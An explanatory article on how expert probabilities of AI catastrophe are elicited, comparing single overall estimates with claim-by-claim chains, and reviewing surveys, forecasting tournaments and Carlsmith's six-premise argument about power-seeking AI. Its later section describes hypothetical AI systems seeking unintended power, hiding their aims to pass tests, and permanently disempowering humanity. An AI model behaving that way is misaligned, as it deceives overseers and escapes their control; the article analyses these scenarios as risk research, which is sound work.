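# Asking Experts About AI Risk: One Overall Probability or Claim by Claim

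## One overall probability or a chain of claims

Expert estimates of AI risk are the probabilities that researchers, forecasters and executives give for artificial intelligence causing a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. An interviewer can collect them in two ways. The first is to ask for a single probability of the final outcome, called an overall estimate, a holistic estimate or p(doom). The second is to split an argument that AI will cause the catastrophe into separate claims, called premises, ask how likely each one is, and calculate the probability of the outcome from the answers. This produces a claim-by-claim estimate. The two methods can give different numbers for the same person, and nobody can yet check either number against events.

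Overall estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary widely. Scribner (2026) collected several in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, written for the news outlet Axios. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chance at 99.99%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts it between 10% and 20%, and adds that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers the catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of this spread reflects disagreement about AI itself, but some may come from the question and the method of asking, an effect that is easiest to see in one person's answers.

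### One expert, two answers

Imagine Ines, an AI researcher. An interviewer asks her how likely it is that, by 2100, AI will kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. She thinks for a minute and answers 20%. A week later a second interviewer brings her three premises and asks her to judge each one on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. By 2100, companies and governments put AI systems in charge of much of the economy and its infrastructure. Ines gives this 60%.
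2. Some of those systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. She gives this 50%.
3. Those systems gain enough power to end human control for good. She gives this 40%.

Multiplied together, her answers come to 12%.

The 20% and the 12% are degrees of belief rather than frequencies, since there are no past cases to count. *Interpretations of Probability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how philosophers use subjective probabilities to model states of opinion. Titelbaum defines the "subjective interpretation" as the view that a probability statement expresses the speaker's confidence in a proposition. When Ines says 12%, she means roughly that she finds the catastrophe as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 12 red balls and 88 white ones. Another person with the same information may say 2% without making an arithmetic mistake.

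The second and third of her answers are conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability that B is true if A is. The chain rule combines such probabilities into the probability that several claims are all true:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

A hundred equally likely futures can illustrate the rule. In 60 of them, AI systems run much of the economy. In half of those 60, or 30, some of the systems seek power. In 40% of those 30, or 12, they end human control, so the probability of all three is 12%. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it is exact even when the claims are not independent. If a claim-by-claim estimate is wrong, either the probabilities used are wrong or the chain leaves something out.

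An expert can get the inputs wrong by forgetting to assume that the earlier claims are true. Suppose Ines judges each claim on its own. Systems in charge of the economy seek power in only 30 of the hundred futures, so she would say 30% for the second claim and, by the same reasoning, 12% for the third. Multiplying 60%, 30% and 12% gives about 2%, which is too low because it counts her doubts about the earlier claims two or three times.

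Multiplying the answers also compounds small errors. If Ines lowers each of her original answers by ten percentage points, to 50%, 40% and 30%, the product falls from 12% to 6%. If she raises each by ten points instead, the product is 21%. Few people could defend 60% against 50% for a claim about the year 2100, yet errors of that size can move the product anywhere from 6% to 21%. Longer chains are even more sensitive. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, while six at 70% give 12%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but someone who is too sceptical about one premise may well be too sceptical about all of them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for reaching too low a probability by listing many required stages and multiplying their probabilities.

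Then there is whatever the chain leaves out. Ines's three premises describe one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems that already run the economy take over. They leave out, for example, a terrorist group that uses AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone. To get the full probability, she has to add the catastrophes that happen even though at least one premise is false:

P(catastrophe) = P(all premises true) + P(some premise false) × P(catastrophe | some premise false)

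With her numbers, the first term is 12% and the chance that at least one premise is false is 88%. Her two answers agree if she thinks the chance of catastrophe in those cases is about 9%, since 9% of 88% is about 8%, the difference between 12% and 20%. If she thinks catastrophe by other routes is close to impossible, her answers are inconsistent and she has to change either the 20% or her probability for at least one of the three premises, though the arithmetic doesn't determine which.

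If the premises together guarantee the catastrophe but it could also happen in other ways, the product is a minimum for the catastrophe's probability. If every premise is necessary but all of them together might not be enough, the product is a maximum. The product equals the catastrophe's probability only when the premises are both necessary and sufficient.

### Conjunctive and disjunctive models

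In a conjunctive model, an outcome occurs only if all of several conditions hold, while in a disjunctive model any one condition is enough. Arriving on time after a journey on three trains is conjunctive, because all three have to be punctual. If each train is punctual 90% of the time and their delays are unrelated, the passenger arrives on time 73% of the time. Missing a morning meeting is disjunctive for someone who might oversleep, fall ill or get stuck in traffic. If each of these has a 10% chance, independent of the others, the chance of missing the meeting is 27%.

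If a catastrophe requires several conditions to all hold (a conjunctive model), it can't be more probable than the least probable condition, and a long list of conditions tends to produce a low number. If any one of the conditions is enough (a disjunctive model), the catastrophe is at least as probable as the most probable condition, and a long list tends to produce a high number. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who treated catastrophe from power-seeking AI as depending on six premises all being true, with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who argued that any of several conditions could bring catastrophe about.

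The same entry notes that both models simplify, since real disasters can mix the two patterns. Ines's case becomes a mixture once she adds the pathogen, because catastrophe follows if her three premises all hold or if the terrorists succeed. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* describes another mixture, in which catastrophe from any one AI project is conjunctive and fairly unlikely, but catastrophe from all projects over time is disjunctive, because one failure is enough. For example, fifty hypothetical independent projects with a 2% risk each would carry a combined risk of about 64%. Real projects copy each other's methods, so their risks are not independent. If all fifty would either fail together or succeed together, the combined risk would still be 2%. Much of the argument over which model is right depends on how strongly the projects' risks are correlated, which a bare list of premises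 does not show.

### Which catastrophe, and by when

Ines's two interviewers asked about the same event, but published estimates often concern different ones. Existential catastrophe, the broadest of the extreme outcomes, means human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers with a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording includes futures in which people survive but have no real say over what happens, so the probability of this outcome must be at least as high as that of extinction alone.

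Other researchers ask about deaths. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together specialists and superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the results, says it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the participants' forecasts for catastrophe and extinction from all causes combined, including AI.

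Some recent studies use much lower thresholds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study (a survey in repeated rounds) of 272 experts. It gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss as examples of a "catastrophic" outcome. In May and June 2026, a panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* answered a question about an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

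| Outcome | Period | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| "Catastrophic" outcome, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2025 to 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks, each judged separately | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |
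| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years, any cause | By 2100 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 9% | *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* |
| Human extinction, any cause | By 2100 | Experts 6%, superforecasters 1% | *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI | Next 100 years | AI researchers 5% | Grace and colleagues |

In the tournament, the size of the disagreement between experts and superforecasters depended on the outcome. Experts gave about twice the superforecasters' probability for catastrophe and six times their probability for extinction. On the 2026 panel, which considered a much milder event, superforecasters gave the higher probability.

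Differing time horizons cause similar trouble. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey by Grace and colleagues points out that a probability for all time must be at least as high as one for the next century. Individuals often choose their own horizon or give none. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists three recent figures for human extinction. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, said more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no date in the statement Klainerman cites. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) gives the same figure. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

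One person could hold the first two views at once, for example by giving extinction a 12% chance within the next decade and a further 38% chance after that. The third view is a conditional probability without an overall estimate. If someone shared Williams's 70%, gave regulation or a slowdown an even chance, and put the risk at 10% if either happened, their overall estimate for the same three years would be 40%. If they were nearly sure of regulation, it would be close to 10%.

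### Summarising many answers

Most of the group figures in the table are medians. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. The two can differ widely for AI risk. When Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or disempowerment without a time limit, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Five answers of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would give the same two figures. The 65% answer accounts for most of the mean but affects the median no more than the 10% answer does.

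Neither the median nor the mean shows much about disagreement among low estimates. If the most sceptical of those five people changed their answer from 0.1% to one in a million, the median would not change and the mean would fall by about 0.02 percentage points, even though the new answer is a thousand times lower and suggests a very different picture of the world.

### Why nobody can score the answers yet

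Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained. After a few hundred forecasts, anyone can check their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If they are well calibrated, it rained on about 30% of the days when they gave a 30% chance of rain. The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy, and lower scores are better. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

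A forecast of a one-off catastrophe can be checked against only one outcome, which may be decades away. If the catastrophe is extinction, no one will be left to score the forecast. Reaching 2100 safely would give a forecast of 1% a better Brier score than a forecast of 20%, but it would be weak evidence that the 1% forecast was right. The first forecast gives a safe outcome a 99% chance and the second gives it 80%, so that outcome is only about 1.2 times as likely under the first.

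Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed two ways to get feedback sooner. Forecasters can answer short-term questions about early warning signs, or separate teams of accurate forecasters can predict the median of each other's long-term answers, which they call reciprocal scoring. They describe this second kind of measure as an imperfect proxy for accuracy. It rewards people for knowing what other good forecasters think, and those forecasters may all be wrong.

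Accuracy on short-term questions has not yet shown whose long-term estimates deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that have known outcomes. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. For example, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Among individual participants, however, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, so these results give little reason to trust the more worried experts over the superforecasters on AI risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found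 that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They also acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events.

The remaining tests of the two methods are indirect. Researchers can test whether people's answers shift when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and whether splitting a question into parts makes people more accurate on questions whose answers are already known. They can simulate experts whose errors they control, or study fields such as nuclear safety that have used formal methods of asking experts for decades. They can also check whether one person's answers are consistent with each other. Ines would fail this test unless she could name other routes to catastrophe that account for her missing eight points.

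## Surveys that ask for one overall probability

In October 2023 Grace and colleagues invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues to take a survey on the future of their field. With 2,778 participants, it was the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, repeated it in 2024, but in mid-2026 its FAQ still listed those results as "coming soon". The 2023 answers remain the usual benchmark, although they predate three years of fast progress in AI.

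### Four wordings in one survey

Nearly every researcher answered two questions about the worst outcomes. In one, which went to everybody, respondents had to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the other, respondents gave the probability of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Grace and colleagues distributed three versions of this question at random. The general version gave the cause as "future AI advances", another added a limit of 100 years, and the last gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

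| Wording | Respondents | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, one of five | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so the question about control should not get a higher probability than the general one. Its median answer was twice as high, but the two sets of answers differed less than the medians suggest. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and the share giving 10% or more was 47% for the general question and 51% for the one about control, just enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. A four-point gap between random groups of this size could be chance.

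The means differ more, at 16.2% for the general version, 14.4% for the 100-year version and only 9% for the "extremely bad" category. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the 14.4% as "extinction risk", although the wording also covered disempowerment. One would expect the "extremely bad" category to draw the highest answers, because respondents had to assume that very capable AI will exist and could count bad outcomes short of extinction. The format probably lowered the answers because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes. Someone who would answer 50% if asked only about extinction would have just 50% left for the other four.

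The same researchers' answers about dates depended much more on wording than their answers about extinction did, at least among the extinction questions that asked for a percentage. Grace and colleagues gave half of them a probability and asked for the year in which machines would have that chance of outperforming humans at every task. They gave the other half years and asked for the probabilities. The first half's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second half's put it 34 years away.

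In January 2024, headlines everywhere reported that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But the researchers disagreed widely. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the psychologist Julian Kauk reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the general version of the survey question ranged from 0% to 70%. AI Impacts acknowledges that the wording also leaves unclear how much of each person's estimate was for extinction, and that AI researchers often seem more worried about other outcomes.

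A more common complaint is that worried researchers were more likely to reply, since only 15% of those invited took part. AI Impacts answers that the invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but no risks, that respondents received $50, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. It also found the same 5% median among people who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so a committed minority did not produce the median. But with so few replies, nobody can rule out that researchers who find the subject silly ignored the invitation more often than their colleagues did.

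### The 2022 tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put much more work into their forecasts. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts wrote out their reasoning, argued in teams and revised their forecasts. The organisers paid prizes for good arguments and used reciprocal scoring to reward forecasts for dates after 2030. Under the strict definition in the AI question, AI had to cause human extinction or reduce the world's population to below 5,000.

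| Median probability of AI extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 8 |

Only about 30 AI experts took part, so their median is fairly uncertain. Grace and colleagues, who compare the tournament with their own survey, give a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the experts' figure for 2100 and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters', so the eightfold gap could be much smaller or larger. Knowledge of AI probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because specialists in nuclear and biological risk gave 2% and generalists in existential risk gave 4.75%, both closer to the AI experts' figure than to the superforecasters'.

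The teams' written arguments explain some of the low numbers. Several teams stressed that killing nearly everyone would be hard, because an AI would have to hunt down islanders, desert peoples and uncontacted tribes who pose no threat to it. With 5,000 survivors, the answer would still be "no extinction". This is a reasonable argument about extinction, but it has no bearing on whether humanity could permanently lose control of its future. A superforecaster could accept it, answer 0.38% in the tournament and, without contradiction, give a much higher number to the question Grace and colleagues asked.

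Timing is another possible source of the gap. If the superforecasters differed only in expecting advanced AI to come later, their estimates should approach the experts' once both groups assume an early arrival. In a follow-up survey, the organisers told participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the two dozen or so AI experts. The ratio between the two groups' medians fell from about nine to six, so timing seems to account for a small part of the disagreement. The comparison is rough because the follow-up question did not say that AI had to cause the extinction.

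### Percentages and odds

The largest effect of question format in this literature comes from a side experiment on the public. The tournament's organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, and when they asked for percentages, the median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, they showed respondents from the same sample ten probabilities for comparison, such as a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 chance that a person dies from lightning, and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X". This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

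The estimate for extinction had fallen by a factor of 750,000 (5% is 1 in 20), and the estimate for AI by a factor of 600,000.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, quotes this passage of the tournament report and attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain guess to stay close to whatever number the person has just seen. Lightning deaths and lottery odds may pull answers down, or a request for a percentage may push them up, because people rarely use percentages for anything rarer than 1%. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by several orders of magnitude (powers of ten), but we can't tell from the experiment which. The experiment also introduced the "1 in X" format and the list of rare events together, so separating their effects would require asking for percentages with the same list, and for odds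 with a list of everyday events.

AI Impacts doesn't think the researchers who said 5% also meant something far smaller. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, and it's hard to see why they would write 5. Many other respondents wrote 10% or 50%, which would be strange if small numbers were only clumsy ways of saying "practically never". AI Impacts also points out that, as far as it knows, the effect has appeared only once, and that the tiny numbers might be the less reliable ones.

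The point about whole numbers assumes that people have a probability in mind before they read the question. If they instead pick a figure that looks modest on the scale in front of them, 5% is a natural choice. titotal describes another way to arrive at 5%. Ed, an imaginary friend who knows nothing about volcanoes, is asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to erupt catastrophically within 50 years. Being 99% sure that it won't would feel arrogant to him, so he says 5%, whereas the best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

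AI Impacts has a better argument: researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines, and so should have been harder to anchor, gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than the rest. But people who consider a risk negligible don't usually spend much time thinking about it, so this group may already have been more worried. The tournament's organisers tried the odds format only on the public, so it's unclear how much it would change experts' answers.

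### Measuring the spread

Subtracting one small probability from another hides most of the disagreement. For 2030, the AI experts' 0.02% is 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%, but the two are only about 0.02 percentage points apart. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios take up equal distances, so 0.01% is as far from 0.1% as 1% is from 10%.

On this scale, forecasters disagree far more within each group than the groups disagree with each other. The highest superforecaster estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. A single outlier can produce a range that wide, so percentiles are a fairer measure. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Vasco Grilo converted the tournament's forecasts to annual risks and compared the 95th percentile with the 5th. The ratio was about 489,000 for AI and under 6,000 for nuclear war. Over the whole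 period to 2100, the middle 90% of AI forecasts ran from roughly one in a million to 37%.

Seven of Grilo's 163 forecasts for AI were exactly zero, and six of those came from superforecasters. Zero has no logarithm, so an analyst using logarithms has to drop or replace these answers. Grilo left them out, while titotal plotted them as one in a quadrillion. A forecaster who types zero may consider the event impossible or may just be rounding down, and the data don't distinguish the two. Leaving zeros out makes the spread look smaller than it was. Including even one makes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n answers, equal to zero, but has little effect on the median.

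Even without the zeros, the choice of average matters. For AI, the highest of the usual averages in Grilo's analysis was about 22 times the lowest, though individuals differed by far more. Some evidence favors medians over individual answers. On the tournament questions that have resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast beat individual participants by roughly one standard deviation of accuracy. Those were short-term questions, many of them about things that change slowly, so it is hard to know how much of the advantage would hold for forecasts about 2100.

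Forecasters disagreed more about 2030 than about 2100 in relative terms, which seems backwards, since the near future ought to be easier to predict. titotal's chart shows that the AI experts' answers for 2030 ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. For 2100, all but two outliers lay between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. One possible reason is that small probabilities have no natural floor, a point titotal makes about estimates of existential risk in general. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it's below a billion and well above ten thousand, but someone who thinks extinction by 2030 is very unlikely has no similar limit on how small an estimate to give. In percentage points, the disagreement between the two groups is larger for 2100. Their medians are 0.02 points apart for 2030 and 2.6 points apart for 2100, and the larger gap matters more for most decisions.

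### Three surveys from 2026

Of the professional groups covered here, people who work on the problem gave the highest median. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leading figures in existential risk and AI safety, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

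The question did not mention AI, so the 25% figure covers all causes. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future need not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind existed. The group also overrepresents people who worry about the risk, because few people who think it is one in a million build a career on it. This probably explains why the answers differ by a factor of only 19, while those in the tournament differed by a factor of billions.

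*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of a lecture audience at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk on its argument, and then Kestin, a physicist, questioned him and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both before and after the event. They were asked the general question from the researchers' survey, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", and chose among seven ranges instead of writing a number.

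The median answer rose from the 40–60% range before the talk to the 60–80% range afterwards. Using the midpoint of each range, Kestin and Soares calculated that the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

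Before the talk, the audience's mean was already 34 points above the AI researchers' 16.2%, a much larger gap than any change the talk produced. Kestin and Soares name several possible reasons, including the audience's interest in an event with an alarming title, the added assumption about unimpeded companies, the answer ranges and the years between the surveys. The ranges may have raised the estimates. Five of the seven lie entirely above 20%, and the lowest, "Under 5%", covers both 4% and one in a billion. The middle range is 40–60%, so a respondent with no firm view who picks the middle of the list gives an answer of about 50%.

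In November 2026, Kauk put the general question, word for word, to 241 large language models from 33 developers and told them to use as many decimal places as they needed. He ran each model five times and averaged its answers. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 among the researchers.

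Kauk doesn't treat this agreement as evidence about the risk, and he is surely right. The models were trained on overlapping collections of text, which probably include the surveys he compares them with. References to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters appear in 18% of their explanations. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% at the low end of the price range to 13% at the high end, but price is a poor measure of understanding, and the study can't show why the estimates rise with price.

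People can also be influenced by estimates they have already seen. titotal imagines a prominent thinker who casually estimates a 5% chance of some new danger. Colleagues read the estimate and settle near it, and 5% soon becomes the moderate position in their community. The tournament's briefing material gave participants earlier estimates of AI risk, several of them exactly 5%. Close agreement among forecasters who have read the same numbers is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who worked alone.

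### What each difference in the question does

The summit's 25% is about 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but that gap is a poor measure of how much the two groups disagree about AI. The summit's question covered all causes and counted disempowerment, and people answered it more than three years later, after a great deal of AI progress. Comparisons in which only one thing changes, or nearly so, are more informative.

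| What changes | Medians compared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Format, plus examples of rare events | Public, extinction by 2100: percentage and "1 in X" | 750,000 |
| Horizon | Superforecasters, AI extinction: by 2100 and by 2030 | 3,800 |
| Horizon | AI experts, AI extinction: by 2100 and by 2030 | 150 |
| Respondents | AI extinction by 2100: AI experts and superforecasters | 8 |
| Definition | Superforecasters, AI by 2100: catastrophe (over 10% of humanity killed) and extinction | 6 |

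A longer horizon and a broader definition should raise the probability, so not all of these ratios are errors. The format effect, by far the largest in the table, is the only one that is necessarily a mistake, because 5% and 1 in 20 are the same number. If experts were even a thousandth as sensitive to format as the public was, their answers would shift by a factor of 750, more than the gap between any two of the expert groups' medians for 2100.

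The time horizon matters much less once it is long. In the researchers' survey, removing the 100-year limit raised the share answering 10% or more from 41% to 47% and left the median at 5%. Most people who expect a catastrophe from AI evidently expect it within a century.

Differences between respondents are harder to interpret because they reflect both real disagreement and selection. The respondents in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* resemble junior AI professionals with an interest in safety. Three quarters of them gave more than 10% to "extremely bad" outcomes of very capable AI. Among the researchers in 2023, who were asked almost the same question, 38% gave 10% or more. Epoch AI's respondents may know something that the average researcher doesn't, or they may have taken an interest in the field because they were already worried. Interpretation is harder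 still because expertise in AI doesn't guarantee familiarity with the arguments about its risks, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found among AI experts. The tournament's organisers have since set up a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, to question the same experts repeatedly.

### Should policy rest on these numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They say a forecaster can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, as a car insurer does, on a well-tested theory of how the event comes about, or on personal judgement. They argue that extinction by AI has no close precedents and no such theory, which leaves only judgement. Forecasters earn trust in their judgement through a track record,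 and nobody can build one by forecasting events that happen once or never. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and they don't think expressing a stranger's hunch as a percentage makes it such a reason. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

titotal reaches a similar verdict, that the estimates "are more likely to confuse than to elucidate", and has an example in which past events are plentiful. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks by number of deaths, and the counts follow a regular curve. If one extends the curve until it reaches the whole human population, it gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. titotal doesn't believe this number either. The data cover about three orders of magnitude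 and the extrapolation runs through another seven, where a slight bend in the curve would change the result a thousandfold. AI forecasters have much less than this to go on.

AI Impacts replies that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that rushes or regulates a technology is betting on how large the harms will be, whether or not anyone writes down a probability. The survey is also useful even if its forecasts are inaccurate, because it shows that people were wrong to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough estimates, and a reason to study the question properly rather than to act on the exact figures.

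The reply is right that a decision implies some view of the risk, but often that view is only that the risk is above or below a threshold. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk from AI, and a government would pay for it if it removed at least 0.01 percentage points of risk. The measure is then worthwhile if the risk is at least 0.02%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both well above that, so the government can go ahead without deciding who is right, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Its decision would change only if it accepted the 1 in 30 million that the public gave in the odds format.

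If the measure cost a hundred times as much, it would have to remove a full percentage point of risk to be worthwhile. The risk would then have to be at least 2%, so the measure would be justified by the experts' median but not by the superforecasters'. The government would have to decide which group to rely on, and it couldn't do so from the medians alone. A superforecaster may have arrived at 0.38% by doubting that AGI will come this century, that such systems would turn on people, or that anything could reach the last 5,000 survivors. The percentage doesn't show which of these doubts led to it, and each calls for different evidence.

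## Six premises estimated by Carlsmith, his reviewers and superforecasters

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains one of the most closely reviewed claim-by-claim estimates of AI risk. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and it covers one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070 without anyone intending it. He split the argument for this catastrophe into six premises and gave each a conditional probability. Twelve reviewers and 21 superforecasters later considered the same premises, so readers can see where people with very different overall estimates disagree.

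The premises are about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to reach its objectives. It also has a fairly accurate picture of the effects of gaining and keeping power over people.

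| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
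| 4. High-impact failures: some APS systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith has doubts about the second premise because collections of specialised systems might be able to do most of the work people want done, without any system that plans and understands power.

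He found the third premise harder to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to make a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But the premise concerns only how systems behave in the situations they meet, and ordinary testing might expose many of the badly behaved systems before anybody used them. A system could pass the tests by hiding its aims, and he didn't know how common that would be.

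If the first three premises are true, developers are probably building systems that are both tempting and unsafe, so Carlsmith put the fourth at 65%. Much of his remaining doubt came from the chance that smaller AI failures, or "warning shots", would frighten people into fixing the problem in time. The fifth premise requires a far worse outcome than the fourth, which requires only a trillion dollars of damage, roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas. He still gave the fifth 40%, because a world that had failed to prevent that much damage would already be in trouble. He says he hadn't thought very much about the sixth.

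When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. An appendix with shorter and positively worded versions of the argument gives the same 5%, but he deliberately made his numbers consistent across the versions.

Carlsmith means the 5% as a minimum for catastrophes of this kind. He would add a percentage point or two for other cases, where for example somebody might build a dangerous APS system out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives were weak. He leaves out catastrophes that don't involve AI systems seeking power for themselves, such as one caused by a dictator using obedient AI systems.

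In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note has no new numbers for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he revised or why. Someone who had lost confidence in humanity's ability to respond to AI failures might double the fifth premise from 40% to 80%, which would be enough to pass 10%. Someone impressed by fast AI progress and worried about safety research might get there by raising the first premise to 90% and the third to 60%.

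### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked people with a variety of backgrounds to review a draft of Carlsmith's report. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith says that he and his colleagues approached some reviewers because they expected them to be much more optimistic or pessimistic than the report. Others came through the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Carlsmith and his colleagues did not prioritize finding out what machine-learning researchers in particular thought. The wide range of answers is therefore partly a result of how the reviewers were chosen, and the group doesn't represent any profession.

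The numbered columns below are the six premises. The product is a reviewer's answers multiplied together, and the last column is the overall probability the reviewer gave.

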